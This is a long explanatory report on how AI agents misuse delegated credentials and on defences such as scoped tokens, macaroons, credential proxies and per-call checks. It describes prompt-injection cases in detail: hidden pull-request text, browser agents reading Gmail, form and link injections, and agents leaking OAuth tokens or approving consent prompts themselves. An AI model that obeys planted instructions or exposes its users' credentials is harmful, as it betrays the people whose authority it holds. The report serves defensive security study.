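Anyone who read the reply in time could take over the Perplexity account. A script in the Reddit comment could not have done this, because the same-origin policy would have stopped it from reading Gmail. But an attacker who hijacks the agent doesn't need a script, and Chaikin and Sahib call such protections "effectively useless" in that case.

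The one-time password was a safeguard that relied on only the user being able to read their email. For the same reason, emailing a code to confirm each approval would add little protection against Hossen's attack if the agent could also open the mailbox. A fingerprint or a physical security key would be harder for an agent to supply.

Chaikin and Sahib reported the flaw to Perplexity on 25 July. Perplexity's first fix, made within two days, was incomplete, but by 13 August the flaw appeared to be fixed. Brave published the details a week later, then added a note that further tests had found the flaw still wasn't fully fixed. The pair had an interest in exposing a rival's weaknesses, but they described their method step by step and proposed defences that any browser could adopt. In a second post, *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, they reported further weaknesses in Comet and other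 browsers and called the problem systemic.

### What browser makers have changed

*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a second model that Google has added, the User Alignment Critic, which reviews each action the agent proposes and rejects those that don't serve the user's goal. The critic receives a description of the action but none of the web page's text, so an attacker can't use the page to give it instructions directly.

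Chrome also limits the agent to origins relevant to the task. The full design has one list of origins that the agent may only read and another of origins where it may also click and type. A component that doesn't see page text decides whether to add an origin to either list. The first version had only the second list. This may be why Roesner and Kohlbrenner found, some weeks later, that the agent could still read embedded content from other origins. They also asked how Chrome decides which origins are relevant, and whether malicious text could influence the decision.

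Chrome's agent must ask the user before it visits certain sensitive sites, such as those for banking, or signs in with a saved password. It also tries to pause before purchases, messages and other consequential actions. Google Cloud says that the critic vetoes a hijacked action "instantly", but the company is describing its own product, and Parker gives no success rates.

Other companies have also made changes. Roesner and Kohlbrenner report that Anthropic blocks Claude for Chrome from some sensitive sites. *Prompt injections in agentic browsers*, on Sahib's personal website, credits OpenAI with adopting several of Brave's recommendations in Atlas. Many researchers want browsers to go further and extend the same-origin policy to agents. Trail of Bits, a security company, makes this its main recommendation in *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026). It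 demonstrates attacks there but doesn't name the products, because their makers declined to coordinate disclosure. Wang, Chen and colleagues address the same problem in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026).

Limits on origins would probably have stopped the Comet attack, because summarising a Reddit page doesn't require Gmail. They would probably also have stopped Hossen's consent attack, where the agent needed only the page it was summarising. But they wouldn't stop the webhook attack, because a user who asks the agent to complete the setup wants it to use the settings page, and only the destination address is wrong. Chrome's critic would have trouble catching this too, because the user's task doesn't contain an address to compare with the attacker's. Limits on origins would have similar trouble with the near-miss test, where the agent is on the right site but requests access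 to the wrong account.

Asking the user to confirm the address could catch the mistake, if the user knows what the address should be. Roesner and Kohlbrenner doubt that browsers can rely on this, citing research in which people overlooked warnings. Their paper recommends that people avoid agentic browsers for now, while their project website, last updated in April 2026, advises only caution.

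## What has happened to agents in use?

Most published cases of agents misusing their authority are demonstrations in which researchers attack a product and report the flaw to its maker. A few are attacks with victims. It helps to compare the cases by whose credential the agent used, how the attacker's text reached it, what the agent did, and whether task-scoped authority, which permits only the actions and resources that one task needs, would have stopped the attack.

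### Meta's account-recovery agent

The largest known case with victims involved High Touch Support, an AI-assisted tool that Meta offered to people locked out of Instagram. Attackers asked it for access to other people's accounts. Krebs on Security (2026) describes a video that pro-Iranian hackers released on Telegram, in which the attacker tells the assistant to link an account to a new email address. The assistant sends that address a one-time code that lets the attacker reset the password.

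The intruders briefly defaced the accounts of the Obama White House and the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force. They also claimed to have taken short account names with a resale value of more than half a million dollars. The Decoder's *Instagram AI chatbot breach may have affected over to 20,000 accounts* reports Meta's figures. The attacks began around 17 April 2026, Meta discovered them on 31 May, and they affected up to 20,225 accounts. Meta calls this an upper bound because some requests may have come from the accounts' real owners. The attackers could have read direct messages and contact details, but Meta doesn't know what they viewed.

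The agent used Meta's authority, which had to cover every Instagram account because any user might get locked out. Like the employee in Siu and colleagues' salary example, the attackers typed requests into the chat for something they had no right to. They didn't plant any text for the agent to find.

The language model may not have made a mistake. TechRadar's *Meta reveals over 20,000 Instagram accounts hacked and stolen* (2026) quotes a letter in which Meta wrote that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended". Meta said that, because of a bug in a separate code path, the system did not check whether the email address supplied was the one on the account. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher quoted by Krebs on Security, instead compares the chatbot to human support staff, whom attackers can also persuade to hand over an account. Meta has an interest in blaming ordinary code, but its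 explanation fits the video, in which the attacker simply asks. If Meta is right, an ordinary web form with the same bug would have been just as easy to abuse, and a model that resisted every prompt injection would not have protected the accounts.

Task-scoped authority would not have helped much either. Meta could have limited each conversation to a single account, but the attacker would have chosen the account. The system needed to check whether the person asking owned it. Hardy's compiler likewise failed to check whether the user had authority over the billing file.

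Multi-factor authentication protected accounts from the attack. The hackers said their method failed on accounts that had it, and *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (Whittaker, 2026) also describes the affected accounts as those without it. Meta disabled the tool, removed the faulty code, cancelled the reset links and made affected users choose new passwords. It said it would fix the check on email addresses before bringing the tool back.

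### Text planted for a colleague's agent

Programmers who want to change a shared project usually open a pull request, which contains the proposed change and a description of it. A colleague then reviews the request, often with the help of an agent. The colleague may have access to many more projects than the person who wrote the description.

Manifold Security, which sells protection for AI agents, showed how an attacker could exploit this difference. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Azure DevOps MCP Flaw Lets Hidden PR Comments Hijack AI Review* (2026) describes the flaw, which is in the server that connects agents to Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for managing software projects. The server gives an agent the reviewer's permissions, in this test through a personal access token. It also passes the agent the full pull request description, including text that the web page hides from human readers.

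In Manifold's demonstration, hidden text led the reviewer's agent to start an automated pipeline in a different project and read a confidential wiki page that the attacker couldn't open. The agent then posted the page's contents as a comment on the pull request, where the attacker could read them. The reviewer's permissions covered all of these actions. The attack worked with two coding agents, Copilot CLI and Claude Code.

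The attack also required that the attacker had permission to write to a project, that the reviewer had wider access than the attacker, and that the agent could run tools without asking. An approval prompt might have alerted the reviewer to a pipeline starting in an unrelated project. But Manifold notes that teams are moving towards reviews that start automatically, with nobody watching each run.

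A pull request belongs to one project, so a company can tell before the review starts which project the agent needs and give it a token for that project alone. With that token, the agent in this case could not have run the other project's pipeline or read pages outside its own project. The Hacker News also recommends removing tools for running pipelines, reading wikis and posting comments from agents that only review code. The first two are easy to give up, but many teams want a review agent so that it will post comments, and they would have to rely on the narrower token.

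Microsoft had already built a partial defence, called spotlighting, into the server. Spotlighting marks outside text so that the model can distinguish it from instructions. The server applied it to wiki pages and build logs but not to pull request descriptions. Extending it to those descriptions would make attacks harder, although the adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues usually defeated a similar defence. Microsoft called the behaviour "a known class of AI risk" and had not released a fix by 21 July 2026. It advised customers to review proposed changes before asking an AI tool to act on them, but a reviewer using the normal web page would not see the hidden text.

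Microsoft (2026) found a comparable gap in the Claude Code GitHub Action, which runs Anthropic's coding agent as part of a project's automated workflow on GitHub. The agent reads issues, pull requests and comments, some of them from strangers, and these could lead it to expose the workflow's secrets. The Action could remove secrets from the environment where the agent ran shell commands, but this protection did not cover the agent's file-reading tool. Many tasks don't require the project's secrets. For example, an agent that only sorts incoming bug reports could run in a workflow that holds no credentials for releasing software.

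Invariant Labs, another security company, had demonstrated the basic attack in May 2025 on GitHub's own MCP server. Text in a public issue led an agent to read a private repository and publish its contents in a pull request. The attack would have failed if the agent had had access only to the public repository. Willison cited the case when he named the "lethal trifecta", the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out.

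In both the GitHub and Azure DevOps demonstrations, the private data left through the same service that had delivered the attacker's text. A firewall that blocked unknown servers would not have stopped the leak, because the agent never needed to contact one.

### Forms and links from outside the company

An attacker can sometimes take control of an agent without access to a shared project. Microsoft's Copilot Studio lets companies build their own agents, some of which process forms submitted through SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service. Capsule Security found that text typed into such a form could take control of the agent. Adversa AI's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Agent Security Risks* reports that the text overrode the agent's instructions and that the agent sent data out through a connected email action. The agent's authority came from connections the company had set up, and the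 attacker needed no login, according to MITRE's *CVE-2026-21520* (2026), the flaw's entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

MITRE's entry classifies the flaw as command injection, in which a program passes input to a command without neutralising special characters or words. This classification is close to the comparison with SQL injection that David C warned against.

The benefit of task-scoped authority would have depended on the agent's job. An agent that only files the forms doesn't need to send email. But if the agent replies to people who submit forms, it must be able to email the attacker, who submitted one. Limiting the recipients would then achieve little, and the company would instead have to limit what the agent can read, perhaps to records about the person who submitted the form.

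Claw Times (2026) reports that Microsoft patched the flaw on 15 January 2026, after Capsule disclosed it to the company in November 2025. In SC Media's *After the identity fix*, the engineer Nik Kale argues that the patch closed one route for stealing data but left the underlying confused deputy problem unfixed. Claw Times also says that the patch did not fully stop data from leaving, but it is a small secondary site, so that claim needs better support.

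CSO Online (2026) reports that Capsule also found a prompt injection flaw in Agentforce, a Salesforce product for building business agents. Salesforce said it had fixed the specific scenario, and it made human confirmation the default for actions that agents take by email.

An attacker can also deliver a prompt in a link. iTnews' *Microsoft patches single-click Copilot data stealing attack* describes Reprompt, an attack on the consumer version of Copilot that the security company Varonis discovered. When a signed-in user clicked the link, Copilot opened with the attacker's prompt filled in, acted on it, and then fetched more prompts from the attacker's server. The attacker could collect data including the user's name, location and chat history, and the attack could continue after the user closed the tab. Microsoft fixed the flaw in January 2026, and iTnews knew of no reports that anyone had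 exploited it.

Reprompt resembles cross-site request forgery more than it resembles the stranger's email. The attacker's link contained the request, and the browser supplied the user's login. The Lax setting for SameSite cookies would not reliably prevent this, because it still lets the browser send cookies when a user follows a link from another site.

The attack would also be difficult to stop with task-scoped authority. The attacker's text arrived in the box where the user normally types, so software that chose permissions based on the prompt would have granted those needed for the attacker's task. Copilot would first have to confirm that the user had written or approved the prompt, for instance by waiting for the user to press a button.

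OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Microsoft patched another Copilot flaw found by Varonis. This flaw also relied on a crafted link and a prompt that ran automatically, and it affected both the personal and business versions. The OECD used AI to generate the summary, so its details may be wrong. If they are right, a very similar fault appeared in the same family of products seven months after the first patch.

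### Agents that disclose their credentials

Most of these attackers used an agent's access without obtaining the credential. Researchers at Okta tested whether agents would hand over the credential as well. *Phishing the agent* (Kirk and Daly, 2026) examined OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people use for tasks such as managing their inboxes and making purchases. OpenClaw can run on many language models.

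In one test, an agent asked to complete an enquiry form on a mock website for a pie business filled the email field with its whole store of credentials, including passwords, API keys and a GitHub token. The page contained no request for them. The agent used a small model designed to operate without the usual restrictions, so the result is weak evidence about mainstream models.

Claude models often recognised suspicious requests, but not always. The premise of one test was that an attacker had taken over the Telegram account through which a user controlled an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agent agreed that it shouldn't show an OAuth token in the chat and displayed it on the computer's screen instead. After a reset cleared its context, it sent the attacker a screenshot that included the token. In another test, an agent supplied the refresh token for a Gmail account when asked, then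 immediately warned that the user should revoke it.

The Telegram test differs from prompt injection because the attacker controlled a channel that the agent had good reason to trust. The agent could not detect the impostor, just as a website cannot detect that a password was stolen. Better separation of instructions from data would not have prevented the disclosure, but keeping the token out of the agent's reach would have.

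Okta sells products for managing identities and access, including those of AI agents. Kirk and Daly give selected examples without success rates, so their tests show that such disclosures can happen, but not how often. Their main advice, to keep secrets away from the agent where possible, doesn't depend on the rate.

An attacker can also steal credentials without confusing an agent. Microsoft's *Inside a malicious Claude Code-branded extension and its persistent SSH backdoor* (October 2026) described a software supply-chain attack that used the name of Claude Code, a popular coding agent. The extension installed a lasting backdoor through SSH, a standard method of logging in to a computer remotely. An attacker with this access can use any credentials the owner has stored on the computer.

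In *The risks of device code authentication for AI coding agents*, Oren and Edry (2026) showed in a laboratory that device code phishing can be used against coding agents such as GitHub Copilot CLI. Some programs that run in a text window can't display a login page, so they show a short code, which the user enters on the provider's website. The program then receives a token. In device code phishing, the attacker starts the sign-in and persuades the victim to enter the attacker's code, so the token goes to the attacker. The technique threatens any program with this kind of sign-in.

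In both cases the attacker deceives a person and doesn't need an agent to read anything, so training models to ignore planted text would not help. A narrower token would limit what a successful phisher could do, but it would help less against a backdoor, since the attacker could look for other credentials on the same machine.

### How common are real attacks?

Searching the public web for planted instructions is much easier than finding out whether an agent obeyed one. For a study published in April 2026, Google searched Common Crawl, an archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion web pages. Software first looked for typical phrases, such as commands to ignore earlier instructions. Google's Gemini model then classified the intent of each passage, and people checked the results.

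Most of the planted text was fairly innocent. Some people wanted to change an assistant's tone as a prank, and others tried to keep AI systems off their sites or get a business recommended. Google found a small number of attempts to steal data or delete files, mostly crude ones by people who seemed to be experimenting. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

The 32% increase has attracted a lot of attention, but Google did not publish the counts behind it. A rise from 25 cases to 33 would also be 32%. Google searched Common Crawl, which skips sites that require a login, so it covered little social media. The increase is reasonable evidence of growing interest among attackers, but it doesn't show how many agents they hijacked, because Google counted planted text rather than successful attacks.

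For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched about half of the October 2025 archive, covering 1.2 billion web addresses. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Site operators had written roughly 81% of the injections, and less than 2% came from visitors' comments.

Two further sources, searched specifically for injections, brought the total to 15,387 injections. The table gives the number for each purpose. Some injections had more than one purpose, so the figures add up to more than the total.

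| Purpose of the planted text | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupt or degrade the AI system, usually by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 |
| Protect personal information or copyright | 4,093 |
| Detect AI visitors | 3,096 |
| Replace the task, with no clear further aim | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 |
| Extract data | 13 |

Of the 13 attempts to extract data, nine were aimed at the system's instructions and four at secrets. Another 157 injections, counted under disruption, were attempts to insert harmful commands, such as one to delete a database table. Customer-support agents were the main targets of both kinds. Khodayari and colleagues point out that these agents often have access to user data and internal systems, so even rare attacks on them could be serious.

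They also ran 5,200 trials to see whether 13 models would obey such text while summarising a page. Smaller models that received the page as plain text obeyed most often, in 8% of trials. When the page kept its structure, which helps a model identify where text came from, the rate was between 0.2% and 1.1%.

These results suggest that a randomly chosen web page is unlikely to contain an attack. If an agent read 60 random pages a day, it would encounter an injection of any kind about once every five and a half years. But agents don't choose pages at random, and an attacker can send an email or pull request directly to a target. None of the routes used against Azure DevOps, Copilot Studio or Instagram would appear in an archive of public pages.

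Both studies also began by searching for known phrases. This finds text that openly tells a model to ignore its instructions but could easily miss subtler wording like that of Hossen's notes, so the searches are least likely to find some of the most effective attacks.

Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compares Google's study with one by the security company Forcepoint. Neither found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, but Forcepoint thought that the same wording on several domains suggested organised tooling. At least some of this repetition may come from website owners copying text from one another. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections in their data, and that many were in text site owners had added to disrupt or deter automated visitors. Shared wording alone is therefore not enough to identify a criminal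 toolkit.

In August 2026, an SC Media article by a writer at the security company Sophos called data theft through planted text "still mostly theory", because the best-known examples are demonstrations. The article adds that attacks are no longer confined to laboratories and recommends that companies prepare now. This fairly describes the evidence on planted text. The attack on Meta's agent harmed far more people than any documented prompt injection, but it depended on a missing ownership check.

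The lack of known victims has two plausible explanations. Attackers may still find it easier to steal passwords, or some thefts may have gone unnoticed because a hijacked agent leaves ordinary-looking records. Meta's case gives some support to the second. The attacks continued for about six weeks, and Meta discovered them after the hackers had begun defacing prominent accounts, on the day instructions were spreading on Telegram. Quietly copying a wiki page would give a company much less reason to investigate.

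### The cases compared

The table covers the main cases in which an agent or assistant used authority for an attacker. Only Meta's has confirmed victims.

| Case | Whose authority? | How did the text arrive? | What did the agent do, or what could it do? | Would task-scoped authority have stopped it? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's support agent, 2026 | Meta's | The attacker typed it into the chat | Gave attackers control of up to 20,225 accounts | No, because the attacker named the account | Meta disabled the tool and removed the faulty code |
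| Azure DevOps MCP server, 2026 | The reviewer's | Hidden text in a pull request | Copied a confidential page into a comment | Yes, with a token for one project | No fix released by 21 July 2026 |
| GitHub MCP server, 2025 | The agent's user's | A public issue | Published the contents of a private repository | Yes, with access to only the public repository | Demonstrated by Invariant Labs |
| Claude Code GitHub Action, 2026 | The project's | Issues, pull requests and comments | Could expose workflow secrets | Yes, for tasks that need no secrets | Reported by Microsoft |
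| Copilot Studio, CVE-2026-21520 | The company's | A SharePoint form | Sent data out by email | Partly, depending on what the agent had to read and send | Microsoft patched it in January 2026, perhaps incompletely |
| Reprompt in Copilot, 2026 | The signed-in user's | A link with a prompt filled in | Sent personal data to the attacker's server | Not if the prompt determined the scope | Microsoft patched it in January 2026 |

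## How can authority be issued for one task or one call?

A token limited to one project would have stopped the attack hidden in the Azure DevOps pull request. To issue such tokens routinely, developers need a way to derive narrower access for each task from the broad access that a user grants at the start. They can limit what a credential permits, how long it lasts and which program can use it. They can also keep it from the agent altogether. Most available mechanisms do only one or two of these things.

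### Exchanging a broad token for a narrow one

OAuth already has a procedure for narrowing access. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) defines a request in which a program presents one token to an authorisation server and receives a different one. Suppose the mail provider supports this, and the invoice assistant's host program holds the user's token for reading, sending and deleting mail. The exchange would go as follows.

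1. The user asks for a summary of this month's invoices, and the host program works out that the task requires only reading.
2. The host program sends the authorisation server two tokens. The subject token is the user's, and the actor token identifies the assistant. The request also names the mail service and asks for the reading scope.
3. The server checks both tokens. The user's token may contain an entry called "may_act", which lists who may act for the user, and the server can use it to confirm that the assistant is entitled to the exchange.
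4. The server issues a new token and sets its lifetime.
5. The host program attaches the new token to the search for invoices.

The new token might contain these entries:

| Entry | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| sub | The user | Whose authority the token carries |
| act | The invoice assistant | Who is using that authority |
| aud | The mail service | Where the token works |
| scope | Read mail | What it permits |
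| exp | Five minutes from now | When it stops working |

If the stranger's email then leads the model to try to forward a message, the mail service refuses because the token doesn't permit sending. The assistant can still read the whole mailbox, because a token exchange can use only the scopes the mail provider has defined.

The actor token is optional, but without it the new token identifies only the user, and the mail service can't distinguish the assistant from the person. Including it lets the service log that the assistant acted for the user, but not what prompted the call.

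Exchanging a broad token for a narrower one normally leaves the broad one valid. If the host program keeps both and picks whichever one the model's tool call needs, a call to the sending tool will still get the broad token, so the exchange will have achieved nothing. It is safer to keep the broad token in a separate program that the agent can't direct. Cancelling the user's original token doesn't necessarily cancel the new one, which is a good reason to make the new one short-lived. In one of the standard's examples, it lasts a minute. The server usually doesn't issue a refresh token with it.

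Developers can also ask for more than they intend, because a request that lists several scopes and several services covers every scope at every service. If the assistant needs to read mail and write to a file store, a single request for "read" and "write" at both would also let it write to the mailbox. Using a separate exchange for each service avoids this.

When an agent passes work to a sub-agent, a further exchange can produce a token that names the sub-agent as the current actor and lists the first agent inside that entry as an earlier actor. The payment service in the finance example could therefore see that the request had come through an assistant that reads mail. But under the standard, services must ignore earlier actors when deciding on access, so a service that follows it can't refuse the payment for that reason.

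The record of earlier actors may also be incomplete. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, point out that the standard has no common rules for preserving or validating the chain over successive exchanges. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, finds that different kinds of token are also inconsistent in how they represent an agent acting for a user. Both documents propose remedies but are still drafts.

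### Naming the payment, the server and the holder

Rich authorisation requests, an OAuth extension published as RFC 9396, let an application ask for permission to do something specific, such as pay £240 to a named account, where an ordinary scope would cover all payments. The user approves those details, and the bank can refuse a payment that doesn't match them.

This is the only one of the three that restricts what a hijacked agent can do at the right service, but whoever requests the token must already know the details. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond OAuth*, object that each call then needs its own authorisation, which comes close to asking the user to confirm every step. In one of their examples, a user wants to pay "a quarter of my Citi balance", and nobody knows the amount until the agent has looked up the balance. When the assistant pays an invoice, it gets the account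 number from the invoice itself, so a forged invoice would put the attacker's number into the request, and the user would have to notice it.

Resource indicators, published as RFC 8707, let the application name the server where it will use a token. The authorisation server writes that name into the token, and other servers should reject the token. If they do, a malicious server that receives a token from an agent can't use it to log in somewhere else.

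Proof of possession ties a token to its holder. In DPoP (RFC 9449), one version of this, the host program creates a pair of cryptographic keys and the authorisation server links the token to the public key. The host program signs each request with the private key, and the service checks the signature. Someone who copies the token but not the private key can't produce a valid request. DPoP doesn't stop a hijacked agent, because the host program signs whatever calls the model proposes.

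| Mechanism | Effect on a hijacked agent | Effect on a thief with a copied token |
|---|---|---|
| Token exchange | Blocks actions outside the new scope | Leaves the thief with narrow, brief access |
| Rich authorisation requests | Blocks a changed amount or payee | Applies the same limits to the thief |
| Resource indicators | None at the intended server | Makes the token useless at other servers |
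| DPoP | None | Makes the token useless without the private key |

### What the Model Context Protocol requires

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, so its rules decide which of these protections developers get without designing their own. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the revision dated 28 July, makes authorisation optional. A remote server that does support it should follow these rules, among others:

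- The client must name the server it intends to use whenever it requests authorisation or a token.
- The server must check that each token was meant for it, and must refuse any that is invalid or expired.
- The server must not accept tokens meant for other services, or pass them along.

The first rule applies even if the authorisation server ignores the name. According to the accompanying security rules (Model Context Protocol, 2026), a token is tied to a single server only if the authorisation server supports this.

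The ban on passing tokens along prevents a server from relaying credentials that other services issued. Without it, a calendar server could receive a mailbox token from an agent and present it to the mail provider, which could not easily tell who was calling.

A server in front of a mailbox therefore needs another way to log in to the mail provider. Stack Overflow's *Is that allowed?* (2026), written in January about an earlier revision, explains that the protocol leaves this to the server's developer, who may give the server an API key. The agent's token can then be narrow and correctly addressed while the server behind it uses a key to the whole mailbox. Token exchange would be a better choice. Jones and colleagues' main example is a server that trades the token it received for one suited to the service behind it.

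The revision also allows a client to start with little access and request more later. If the assistant tries to send a message with a read-only token, the server should reject the call and list the scopes the operation needs. The assistant's client then requests a new token, which the user may have to approve. This process is closer to task-scoped authority than a single broad grant at the start. The server may also choose the required scopes based on a call's arguments, so it could require a special scope for mail to outside addresses.

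However, the client should request the new scopes along with all those it requested before. The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts the protocol, presents this as a clarification that helps agents with long tasks, since an agent that lost its reading scope on gaining a sending scope would keep interrupting the user. But none of the steps removes a scope when a task ends. If the user lets the assistant send a reply on Monday, Thursday's token for summarising invoices will probably include sending too. Over a long session, an agent that began with narrow access can collect all the permissions a developer would once have requested at the start.

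The rules also don't require anyone to check the values in a tool call. In another article, the Agentic AI Foundation explains that the tool server enforces its own local policy after validating a token. That policy could check the recipient or the amount, but the server's developer has to write the check.

### Restrictions that a holder can't remove

Token exchange requires a request to the authorisation server each time an agent narrows its authority. Macaroons are tokens that a holder can narrow without contacting any server. Security researchers call this attenuation, meaning that each holder can pass on only the authority it has, or less.

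Macaroons rely on a function called HMAC, which takes a secret key and a piece of text and produces a code. Anyone with the key can repeat the calculation, but nobody can feasibly work backwards from the code to the key. The service keeps a secret K and gives the token an identifier, id. The first code is

s₀ = HMAC(K, id)

and each new restriction uses the previous code as its key:

sᵢ = HMAC(sᵢ₋₁, restrictionᵢ)

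Suppose the mail service issues a macaroon for a mailbox and the host program adds two restrictions before giving it to a sub-agent. The codes in the table are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Step | Calculation | Code |
|---|---|---|
| The mail service creates the token | s₀ = HMAC(K, "mailbox 17") | 9f3a |
| The host program limits it to reading | s₁ = HMAC(9f3a, "operation = read") | 41c8 |
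| The host program limits it to one label | s₂ = HMAC(41c8, "label = invoices") | d706 |

The sub-agent receives the identifier, the text of both restrictions and the last code, d706. When the sub-agent presents them, the mail service starts from K and repeats all three calculations. If the result is also d706, the list of restrictions is intact, and the service allows the request only if it satisfies both.

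The sub-agent can add a third restriction, such as an expiry time, by using d706 as the key for another calculation. It can't remove the second restriction, because it would have to present 41c8, which it has never received and can't recover from d706. Removing only the first would require HMAC(9f3a, "label = invoices"), and the sub-agent doesn't have 9f3a either. Changing "read" to "send" would also fail, because the service's calculation would produce a different final code.

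The host program still has the earlier codes. If an attacker can get it to attach the unrestricted macaroon, the later restrictions have no effect, so the restricted version must be the only one the agent can reach. Macaroons also work only if the service can enforce each restriction. A mail provider that doesn't recognise "label = invoices" should reject the token. By itself, a macaroon works for anyone who copies it, although a thief gets only the restricted version.

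The broker that Dantuluri and Sundi built, which limited a hijacked sub-agent to about 1.5 actions, uses tokens of this kind. It also ties each token to one agent and makes it expire quickly. They tried 11 direct attacks, including removing or widening a restriction, and all failed. The broker also rejected 200,000 random or altered tokens, but guessing a valid code was always unlikely to work, so this mainly suggests that the broker has no crude errors in how it reads tokens. They found no existing standard that combines narrower permissions, binding to a holder, a short lifetime and enforcement outside the model each time one agent delegates to another.

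### Keeping the secret away from the agent

A credential proxy is a program that holds a credential and adds it to requests as they leave the agent's environment. The agent might run shell commands in a sandbox that contains no keys. When it contacts the mail service, the proxy intercepts the request, inserts the token and sends it on. A hijacked agent can't leak a token it never had, so a proxy would have prevented several of the disclosures Okta's researchers obtained from OpenClaw.

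But the agent can still use the token. If the proxy adds it to every request addressed to the mail service, the agent can request that the bank correspondence be forwarded, naming the messages and the recipient, and the proxy will supply the permission without checking whether this request should have it. The proxy is then itself a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler when a customer typed the name of the billing file. A proxy that also didn't check the destination would be worse, because it would send the token to the attacker's server if the agent addressed a request there.

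The proxy therefore has to check what it is asked to authorise. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a proxy for agents that manage cloud systems. An agent proposes a change, such as opening port 443 on a firewall to a particular range of addresses. A separate system reviews the proposal and, if it approves, signs a certificate that specifies the operation, the target and the parameters. The proxy creates a credential only if the agent's eventual request matches the certificate. The credential is short-lived and limited to that change, and the proxy uses it itself. An agent with a certificate for restarting a service couldn't use it to delete a database.

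The broker also checks that the certificate is current and unrevoked, and that the system hasn't changed in a relevant way. If someone has shut down the relevant part of the network since the approval, the broker refuses to open the port. Each certificate works once. If the broker crashes when the change may already have happened, it treats the certificate as used and the agent must apply again. This would prevent the duplicate payment that Ding and colleagues describe, in which a restored agent repeats an approved request.

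Some restrictions are too detailed for a cloud provider's own permissions, which may be able to limit a credential to one firewall but not to one port. If neither the provider nor a compulsory checkpoint can enforce a restriction, the broker does not create the credential. This is stricter than the common practice of issuing the nearest broader permission.

He and Yu built a prototype for Amazon's cloud and for Kubernetes, a system for running software on many machines. Its protection depends on the provider rejecting changes from anyone except the broker. If a developer leaves an old administrator key in the agent's environment, the agent can use it to bypass the broker. The broker also enforces whatever the reviewing system has approved, so if that system approves a bad change, the change goes through with valid authorisation.

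### Checking each call

A developer can put a similar check in front of the agent's tools without changing the services behind them. Per-call authorisation means checking each tool call, including its argument values, before it runs. Mellafe Zuvic followed the audit of agent frameworks with ScopeGate, a program that does this without a language model. The operator (the company or person running the agent) writes ScopeGate's rules in advance, and each call goes through five stages.

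1. **Scope.** The tool must be on the operator's list.
2. **Authorisation.** Restricted arguments, such as an account number or a web address, must have values that the operator has approved.
3. **Money ceiling.** A payment or refund must be a real number between zero and the operator's limit.
4. **Idempotency.** Where the rules require it, a call must come with a trusted one-time key, which limits repeated payments.
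5. **Default deny.** ScopeGate refuses any call that hasn't passed all the earlier stages, and any call that causes an error.

Mellafe Zuvic sent ScopeGate the same call that had redirected a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account when LangChain ran it. The call passed the first stage because the tool was on the list. The second stage rejected the call because the attacker's account was not in the approved set, which contained only the merchant's own account. The simulated payment system recorded no change.

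Mellafe Zuvic then tried to bypass ScopeGate with 48 fixed attempts. Some disguised an account number with invisible characters or lookalike letters, and others used misspelt tool names or strange amounts. ScopeGate allowed none of them. An earlier version had let through a payment with the amount "NaN" ("not a number"), because it only checked whether the amount was greater than the ceiling, and that comparison is always false for NaN. The current version requires the amount to be an ordinary number within the range.

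In a second test, a language model acted as the attacker and received ScopeGate's reason for each refusal. Over 40 rounds it made 29 unauthorised attempts, all of which failed, along with nine malformed calls and two harmless ones that ScopeGate correctly allowed. These tests are small. The variety of the attempts matters more than their number, because ScopeGate is deterministic code and anyone who found a gap could exploit it every time. Mellafe Zuvic says the finding that no attack succeeded applies only to these attacks and this attacker, and calls for outside testing over longer periods.

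ScopeGate also allowed all ten legitimate calls in a test of whether it obstructs normal work. Ten calls can't represent the awkward cases a real business would produce, such as a supplier who has just changed banks.

Mellafe Zuvic states that the gate limits the effects of an injection but doesn't remove it. The model remains hijacked and can still give the user false information, because ScopeGate checks tool calls, not the text of answers. The gate also can't detect a bad choice among approved values. A hijacked agent could pay the wrong supplier from the approved list, or overpay the right one, as long as the amount stayed below the ceiling. The published procedure compares each payment with the ceiling separately, so an operator worried about many small payments would need another rule to limit the total.

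### Who writes the permissions?

Every mechanism so far requires someone to decide what a task needs. The agent's own model could decide, since it has read the request and can work out which tools to use. But if it has also read the stranger's email, the text that leads it to request a forwarded message can also lead it to request permission to forward one. Mellafe Zuvic calls a design in which the model decides its own permissions circular. ScopeGate does not allow any part of the policy to come from a model's output, even when the operator is preparing the rules before the agent runs.

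The problem can arise in the Model Context Protocol's step-up procedure. When a hijacked assistant tries to forward a message, the server replies that forwarding requires the sending scope, and the client requests that scope. The only remaining safeguard is the user, who may approve the request because it appears during a task they did ask for. If the agent operates the user's browser, it might approve the request itself, as the agents in Hossen's consent tests did.

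Rules written by an operator avoid this and suit repetitive work. A company that pays the same 40 suppliers each month can list their accounts. Such rules are harder to write for a personal assistant, because its operator can't know in advance whom the user will want to contact. An operator's rules also set general limits, and a particular user may want to allow much less. Sharma and colleagues give the example of a company that limits payments to $500. If the user asks the agent to pay $100, a payment of $499 is within the company's limit but isn't what the user authorised.

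PAuth instead derives permission from the user's own words. In one example, a user asks the agent to pay off a quarter of their Citi credit card balance from their Chase bank account, but only if the card balance is above $1,000.

1. The user signs the text of the task, and both banks receive it.
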